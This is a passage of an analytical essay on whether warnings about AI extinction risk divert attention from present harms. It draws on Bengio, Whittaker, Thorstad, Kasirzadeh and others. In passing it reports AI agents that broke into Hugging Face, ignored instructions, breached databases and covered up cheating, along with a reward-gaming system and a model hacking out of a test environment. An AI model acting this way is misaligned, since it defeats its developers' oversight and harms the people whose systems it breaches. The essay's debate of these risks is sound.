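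None of this affects whether AI could cause extinction. A doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer, and Hinton's silence about Gebru is not evidence about whether people will be able to control a system more intelligent than they are. Critics who want to show that the warning is false have to answer the arguments for it.

Inconsistency matters more for credibility. Most people can't judge the technical arguments themselves, so they rely partly on whether the experts seem to believe what they say. The CAIS statement depends especially heavily on that impression because it gives no argument, only a sentence and the names of people who endorse it.

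Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a chief executive sincerely believes in the risk. They also think that 60% of sincere executives and 90% of insincere ones would keep building AI, the sincere ones for fear that a rival would otherwise win. If they learn that the executive has kept building, they should lower their estimate from 80% to about 73%. The conduct that critics find damning is therefore fairly weak evidence of insincerity if many sincere people would do the same.

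Now suppose that 10% of sincere employees would resign over the risk, but only 1% of insincere ones would. Someone who was 80% sure of an employee's sincerity should be about 98% sure after the employee resigns. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an act that requires sacrifice can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature. Staying wouldn't prove that an employee is insincere, since nine in ten sincere employees would also stay under these assumptions.

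Whittaker's criticism was mainly about standing, which is a person's right to blame others or claim credit for speaking up. A scientist who stayed silent about a colleague's dismissal has little standing to criticise others for ignoring AI's dangers, even if the criticism is correct. Bengio has better standing to urge employees to leave the frontier companies, because he doesn't work for one. The CAIS statement contains no accusation, so people with little standing could sign it without hypocrisy. That may be one reason executives were willing to sign.

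Some critics' own work also weakens their standing. A computer vision researcher who publishes another method for tracking pedestrians may be right to complain that people who warn of extinction neglect surveillance, but has less standing to do so than Gebru, who lost her job.

### How to find out what signing does

Neither the MIT interviews nor the Elsevier study compares signatories with similar researchers who didn't sign, both before and after the signing. A study of the CAIS statement could do this by matching each academic who signed with one who didn't but who had worked on similar topics, at a similar career stage and in the same country. It could then compare their published papers, grants, patents and company ties over several years on either side of May 2023.

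Testing whether signing changed academics' work requires data on their papers from before they signed. Suppose signatories devoted 10% of their papers to AI's risks before the statement and 25% afterwards. If the share among similar colleagues who did not sign rose from 10% to 20% over the same period, signing can account for at most 5 of the 15 percentage points. ChatGPT and the general excitement about AI would explain the other 10.

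Even those 5 points might not be an effect of signing, because some people sign when they have already decided to change direction, as Hinton did. The organisers of a new statement, who usually contact researchers privately before publication, could control for this by inviting a random half of a long list then and the other half a year later. If the invitation led 30% of the first group to sign, and that group's share of work on AI's risks rose by 3 percentage points more than the other group's, signing would have raised the share by about 10 points among those signers (3 divided by 0.30).

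This calculation assumes that an invitation doesn't affect people who decline it, which may be wrong. In Lee and Hsieh's experiment, people who declined to sign and then donated to the education charity gave about 30% more than donors in the control group, perhaps because they felt guilty. Organisers might also dislike the idea, since they want as many names as possible on the first day.

Such a study should count work on present harms separately from work on extinction, because a signatory might do more about extinction and less about surveillance, and a single total would hide the change. That shift would be a small-scale example of what the critique describes, since the warning would have diverted the signatories' own attention.

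## Must society choose between present harms and extinction risk?

A researcher who switches from studying surveillance to studying extinction risk has chosen between them, but that doesn't mean society must. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio denies that this is an either/or choice. He wrote the FAQ soon after the CAIS statement to answer objections he had been hearing, including the diversion critique. He called it a very important point, but asked whether we should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts.

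Bengio also believed that media attention to extinction was speeding up regulation, and so doing more against current harms than any earlier effort. Governments' later actions only partly support this claim. The comparison with climate doesn't depend on the claim, because the comparison is about what people ought to care about, and two problems that both deserve attention can still compete for people's time.

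Droughts and rising seas have a common cause, so a country that cuts its emissions helps with both. AI's present harms and the risk of extinction have no such common cause. The face recognition software behind a wrongful arrest and a model that hacks its way out of a test environment are different products, usually from different companies.

There is also much less agreement about AI than about climate change. The researcher who analysed search data in 2023 pointed out that hardly anybody who worries about the damage climate change does now dismisses the damage it will do later. But many people who study AI's present harms think the risk of extinction is negligible or unknowable.

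Blake Richards and two others who wrote the Noema essay said much the same in a September 2023 interview. They noted that scientists understand the effects of greenhouse gases far better than those of future AI, and know what to do about them. Richards compared the state of AI to climate science in the 1970s, before the data were clear. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble what climate scientists had by 2000. He conceded that earlier limits on emissions would have made today's transition easier, but thought that limiting industry too early would have deprived people of many of its benefits. His concession makes the 1970s an awkward example to use in an argument for waiting.

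Two problems can compete for money even when people agree that both matter. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some people find it odd that campaigners have put so much effort into climate change, where each country pays for a benefit that the whole world shares, when cleaner air would help people at home almost immediately. One answer is that rich countries took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution. But somebody still has to decide how much to spend on each.

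### Probability times magnitude

The usual argument for putting extinction first relies on the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. This is an average over the possible outcomes. For extinction, the number killed would be everyone alive, about 8 billion people.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
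| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |

Whether the risk of extinction outweighs a present harm from AI depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody has measured. In expected deaths among people now alive, a 1% chance of extinction outweighs almost any present harm, but a present harm that kills 10,000 people outweighs a one-in-a-million chance.

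Bengio suggests breaking the probability into four parts, which he calls A, B, C and D. A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If they do, B is the chance that someone deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic, and C is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences protect us anyway. The overall risk is then roughly

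A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D).

Someone who puts A at 50%, B and C at 20% each and D at 80% gets a risk of 3.6%. Someone who puts A at 10%, B and C at 1% each and D at 99% gets about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. These inputs are invented, but neither set is absurd, and one result is about 1,800 times the other. The formula shows where two people disagree, but it doesn't improve their guesses. Bengio's catastrophes also include severe damage to democracy and human rights, so we can't multiply the result by 8 billion to estimate expected deaths.

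Richards objects to such numbers altogether. He compares them to a poll of palaeontologists on the colour of an extinct dinosaur, which would produce an average and a confidence interval without anyone knowing the colour. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton has put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, but said such numbers are "all just gut feelings". Big Technology calls the risk completely unquantifiable, but also calls it unwise to dismiss the fear.

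A donor needs to know how much a grant would reduce the risk, as well as how many deaths to expect. Suppose a grant would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, however large the risk is. It would save 8,000 lives on average if the chance of extinction is 1%, but less than one if the chance is one in a million. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk, the grant would save none, however likely extinction is. A grant that pays lawyers to defend people whom software has misidentified may do less good in theory, but the donor can find out whether it worked.

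### How low should the bar be?

Price bases his reply to *Nature*'s editors on the size of the possible disaster. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

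Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to how safe AI should be. Airlines have about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. An equally small chance of extinction would still mean 800 expected deaths, so his standard isn't excessive. But it is unclear whether the equivalent of a flight would be a new model, a year of research or the whole development of superintelligence, and the standard would be far stricter for some of these than for others.

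Price also answers the objection, called Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the disaster is big enough, anyone can block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but these estimates are the same gut feelings that critics distrust.

His principle works best as an argument for investigating the danger. An inquiry requires few resources, so even weak evidence can justify one. Halting a technology takes stronger evidence, because people may also die if a halt delays useful medicines. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) mention halicin and abaucin, two new antibiotics that researchers found with AI's help, which kill some bacteria resistant to older drugs. A person could agree with Price that scientists should take extinction seriously and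 still not want it to be a global priority.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad writes that the unusual level of policy interest in extinction needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that one of the two leading arguments isn't strong enough. That argument is that because power is useful for almost any goal, an advanced AI would seek power whatever its goal, and might end up taking it from us.

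Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but denies that AI systems would therefore want it so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, as the argument requires. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Simple systems do sometimes pursue the wrong goal. One, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. But Thorstad thinks language models understand far more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

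Thorstad also examines a mathematical version, which counts the possible sets of goals an AI could have. A running system has many options and one that has shut down has none, so under most sets of goals a system does better to keep running. He imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can enter but never leave. By the same count, most systems would go there and stay. So either the danger has an easy solution, or we can't predict how a system will behave by counting goals.

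The bank example is persuasive, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a model can explain why an action is wrong and take it anyway. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating. The article finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, and their actions were very far from disempowering humanity. But the agents evidently didn't need to want world domination to do something their developers hadn't wanted.

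Thorstad has shown that some arguments for catastrophe have gaps, which leaves the probability unknown rather than low. People could also use AI to make a biological weapon, a danger that doesn't depend on AI seeking power. If his criticism is right, present harms from AI don't automatically become a higher priority, because he says poverty, global health and climate change would also become relatively more attractive causes.

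### The objection from justice

Meredith Whittaker's objection goes beyond probability. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she criticized people who start to care only when AI threatens the most privileged. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she applied this criticism to Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. She took him to mean that the present harms weren't existential to him, a rich man with investments in AI companies. AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* also stresses that AI's present threats disproportionately affect society's most vulnerable people.

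People who warn of extinction can reply that it would kill vulnerable people too. Most of the world's 8 billion people are not privileged, and the poorest would probably have the least protection in any smaller disaster. This rebuts the suggestion that extinction is a rich man's problem, but not the complaint about when people start to care. That complaint seems fair to make against someone who ignored Gebru in 2020 and unfair to someone who has worked on both problems all along.

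The objection is stronger as a criticism of comparing harms by expected deaths, which leaves out who caused a harm, who profited from it and who has already suffered from earlier injustices. A driver who knocks down a pedestrian can't leave the scene on the grounds that a donation to a malaria charity would save more lives. Similarly, a researcher who filmed people without consent and released the footage still owes those people something, even if the researcher also reduces the risk of extinction.

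But a duty to repair harm falls mainly on those who caused it, so it doesn't determine what a foundation that never built AI should fund. Justice also can't always come first. If extinction had a 50% chance of happening this decade, very few people would want a government to address biased hiring first. Justice can raise how likely extinction must be before it should take priority, but the size of the risk still matters.

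Whittaker thinks the risk of extinction is very small. She told Fast Company there was no evidence that AI models had "the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. The usual arguments that AI could cause extinction don't require consciousness, since a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Bengio replies that unplugging might not work, because software is easy to copy and people who depended on a system might resist switching it off. So the dispute is partly about how dangerous AI will be, even though it sounds like one about justice.

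Jecker and colleagues also object to longtermism. They report that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that it favours moving resources away from the global poor and towards preventing extinction. They also argue that if AI ended humanity, the people who would then never exist would not be wronged. If so, counting the trillions of people who might live in the future would exaggerate the stakes. But the table above counts only people who are alive now, so people can worry about a 1% risk without being longtermists.

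Jecker and colleagues also place extinction from AI in a longer list of dangers, including nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant microbes. They think it inconsistent to halt AI for fear of extinction while doing little about the others. They assume that the other dangers are at least as likely to become existential, but give no figures. They also say that most discussions of AI's existential risk leave these dangers out, although the CAIS statement named pandemics and nuclear war. Still, the list usefully corrects a debate in which people talk as if any time not spent on extinction would go to biased software. Misinformation about climate change or vaccines, which they count among AI's present harms, can also make these other disasters more likely.

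### Is extinction risk still distant?

Critics have often described extinction as a distant problem. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, wrote that the idea of safety behind that year's British summit concerned a future "hundreds of years from now". This was a poor description of what leading signatories believed. Months earlier, Bengio had estimated with 95% confidence that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away.

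Some researchers now think the danger could come much sooner. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. But in September 2026, as he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he also said most people could die.

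Critics who call extinction a problem for later generations are no longer answering what people like Christiano believe. To do that, they have to argue that he is wrong about the next few years, though a closer date doesn't make his prediction more likely to be true.

Some present harms now resemble what x-risk advocates fear. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 also hacked OpenAI itself, according to *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Weapons also concern people on both sides of the debate. Whittaker helped organise Google's workers against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones, and some x-risk groups, including the Future of Life Institute, have campaigned on autonomous weapons.

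The researcher who studied the search data therefore preferred to distinguish grounded risks from speculative ones. This is better than dividing them by date, since critics object to extinction warnings because they see no good evidence for them, not because extinction lies in the future. However, a risk can move between these groups. In 2023, a swarm of agents breaking into a company would have counted as speculation, but it has now happened. That should make people more willing to consider other warnings about agents, though the step from a hack to human extinction remains speculative.

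### Measures that serve both aims, and measures that don't

Bengio sees great overlap between the institutions that would make AI fairer and those that would prevent a catastrophe, since both goals require regulation, oversight, audits and tests for harm. In 2023, Richards and his co-authors suggested that both camps ask politicians for audits, AI systems that people can interpret, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

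| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Checking whether a hiring program rejects more women | Checking whether a model can hack or help build weapons |
| Incident reporting | Recording wrongful arrests and bad medical advice | Recording escapes from test environments |
| Liability | Compensating victims and deterring careless companies | Deterring carelessness before a disaster |
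| Limits on open release | Keeping harmful tools from some users, but perhaps helping monopolies | Keeping the most dangerous models from people who would misuse them |

Whether audits address both present harms and extinction risk depends on the details. An auditor who knows how to detect discrimination may know nothing about biological weapons. A law that requires audits only of the largest models won't cover a small company that sells face recognition to the police. If politicians pass such a law and believe they have dealt with AI, people who study present harms will have gained little from supporting it.

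Incident reporting is easier to share between the two concerns. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* recommends borrowing from existing safety systems, such as the one that tracks medicines' side effects after they go on sale. A regulator using that approach collects reports of what went wrong and looks for patterns, which doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. The same office could receive reports of a wrongful arrest and of an agent that ignored a restriction. It would have to define an incident broadly, though, because a register limited to containment failures would miss the arrest.

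Liability works best for present harms. A person who has lost a job or gone to jail because of AI can sue, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful. After extinction there would be nobody to sue and no court. Even a lesser catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns, so the threat of damages would be too weak a deterrent. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, already doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Liability can help with both present harms and extinction risk up to a point, but anyone who fears extinction will also want rules that apply before the harm occurs.

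The two aims conflict most clearly over open models, which anyone can download and change. Bengio thinks developers should consider not releasing the code and parameters of powerful general systems that someone could turn into weapons. He quotes Hinton's question, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" Ideally, he would have neutral international organisations control such AI systems.

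Many people who study present harms value openness because it lets independent researchers examine a model without the company's permission. They also fear that restrictions will leave a few firms in control. People who worry mainly about a superintelligence have reason to want central control over the technology, but this could increase the power of companies and governments. Those who worry mainly about that power have reason to want the technology more widely spread, which could make the danger from a superintelligence worse.

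A compromise is possible for most models. Bengio would restrict only systems that are not demonstrably safe, and he considers specialised ones inherently much safer. Regulators could also give outside researchers access to a restricted model without publishing it. But somebody has to decide which models are dangerous. A government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, just as Duke's researchers couldn't recall their photographs.

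Surveillance causes a similar conflict. A government might try to monitor everyone's computers to make sure nobody builds a dangerous AI. Bengio rejects this, partly because he thinks authoritarian governments make worse decisions about safety. His answer is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much monitoring of large computing facilities or individual users a democracy should accept.

### Could present harms add up to an existential one?

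So far the argument has assumed that extinction would come from one very powerful system. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller AI harms weaken institutions over the years until some shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

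Different AI systems first cause local damage, for example to the news, the job market or computer security. Because these areas depend on one another, damage to one makes problems in the others worse. If people no longer trust what they read, they find it harder to agree on a response to mass unemployment. Eventually society is so weakened that a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse.

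Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has polluted public debate, surveillance is everywhere and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't restore order, partly because people no longer believe them after years of disinformation, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

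If this can happen, someone who works against manipulation or surveillance today also reduces existential risk, so much of the supposed choice between the two disappears. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of regulators who monitor particular sectors and share their findings, and central oversight of the most advanced systems.

The scenario shows how a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from the worst of that disruption, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience. Her definition depends mostly on the word "unrecoverable", which is the hardest part to support.

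Kasirzadeh also notes that not every social risk has existential implications. A wrongful arrest is a grave injustice even if it never weakens civilisation. If people paid attention to present harms only when those harms contributed to a future collapse, they might again neglect the least powerful victims, since harm to a small group seldom threatens a whole society. Whittaker's objection would then apply to accumulative risk as well. The idea of accumulative risk gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about some present harms, in addition to the reasons that already existed.

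### Working together without agreeing

Other proposals to join the two camps rely on timing. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2019 that decisions made now may heavily constrain people's later choices. For example, a country that lets companies keep their safety tests secret today may find it hard to demand the results once the companies are richer. Price also wants researchers on short-term and long-term risks to work more closely together to avoid wasteful specialisation. He notes that Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher made similar points in 2023. This is good advice for people who set up institutions, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two good applicants for its last grant.

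Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the extinction argument but share the worry that societies prepare too little for catastrophes. In AI as Normal Technology, they cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. They think catastrophic cyberattacks get even less attention than pandemics. They also take Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk seriously, and give the example of chatbots speeding the decline of journalism by sending fewer readers to news sites.

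Their position gives the two camps something to work on together. A hospital that can keep working during a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or an AI system that nobody controls. People can agree to fund that protection even if they disagree about the probability of extinction. However, someone who expects a superintelligence within three years will doubt that better backups are enough.

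A broader coalition might also make advocates for reducing extinction risk more effective. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises a technical community for issuing warnings before building a movement with wide appeal. A Tech Policy Press article predicts that experts in software security, ethics and engineering will join more readily if AI safety recognises their expertise. The public may not be hard to persuade, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not reduce most worries about present harms.

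Some x-risk advocates are wary of such alliances. A campaign that unites people who fear extinction with people who fear job losses or data centres may win power for politicians who care about only one of these issues, or produce a law so vague that it helps with none. A coalition is probably safest when it forms around a specific measure, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, and its members can still oppose one another on open models.

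The wording of warnings also matters. Richards was willing to see conferences, researchers and even funding bodies devoted to extinction risk, but not to call it a global priority, because to him that phrase suggested a response on the scale of the one to global warming. He said he would have supported the CAIS statement if it had described extinction from AI as something researchers need to consider. That wording could have won over some critics, though it would have been much less striking.
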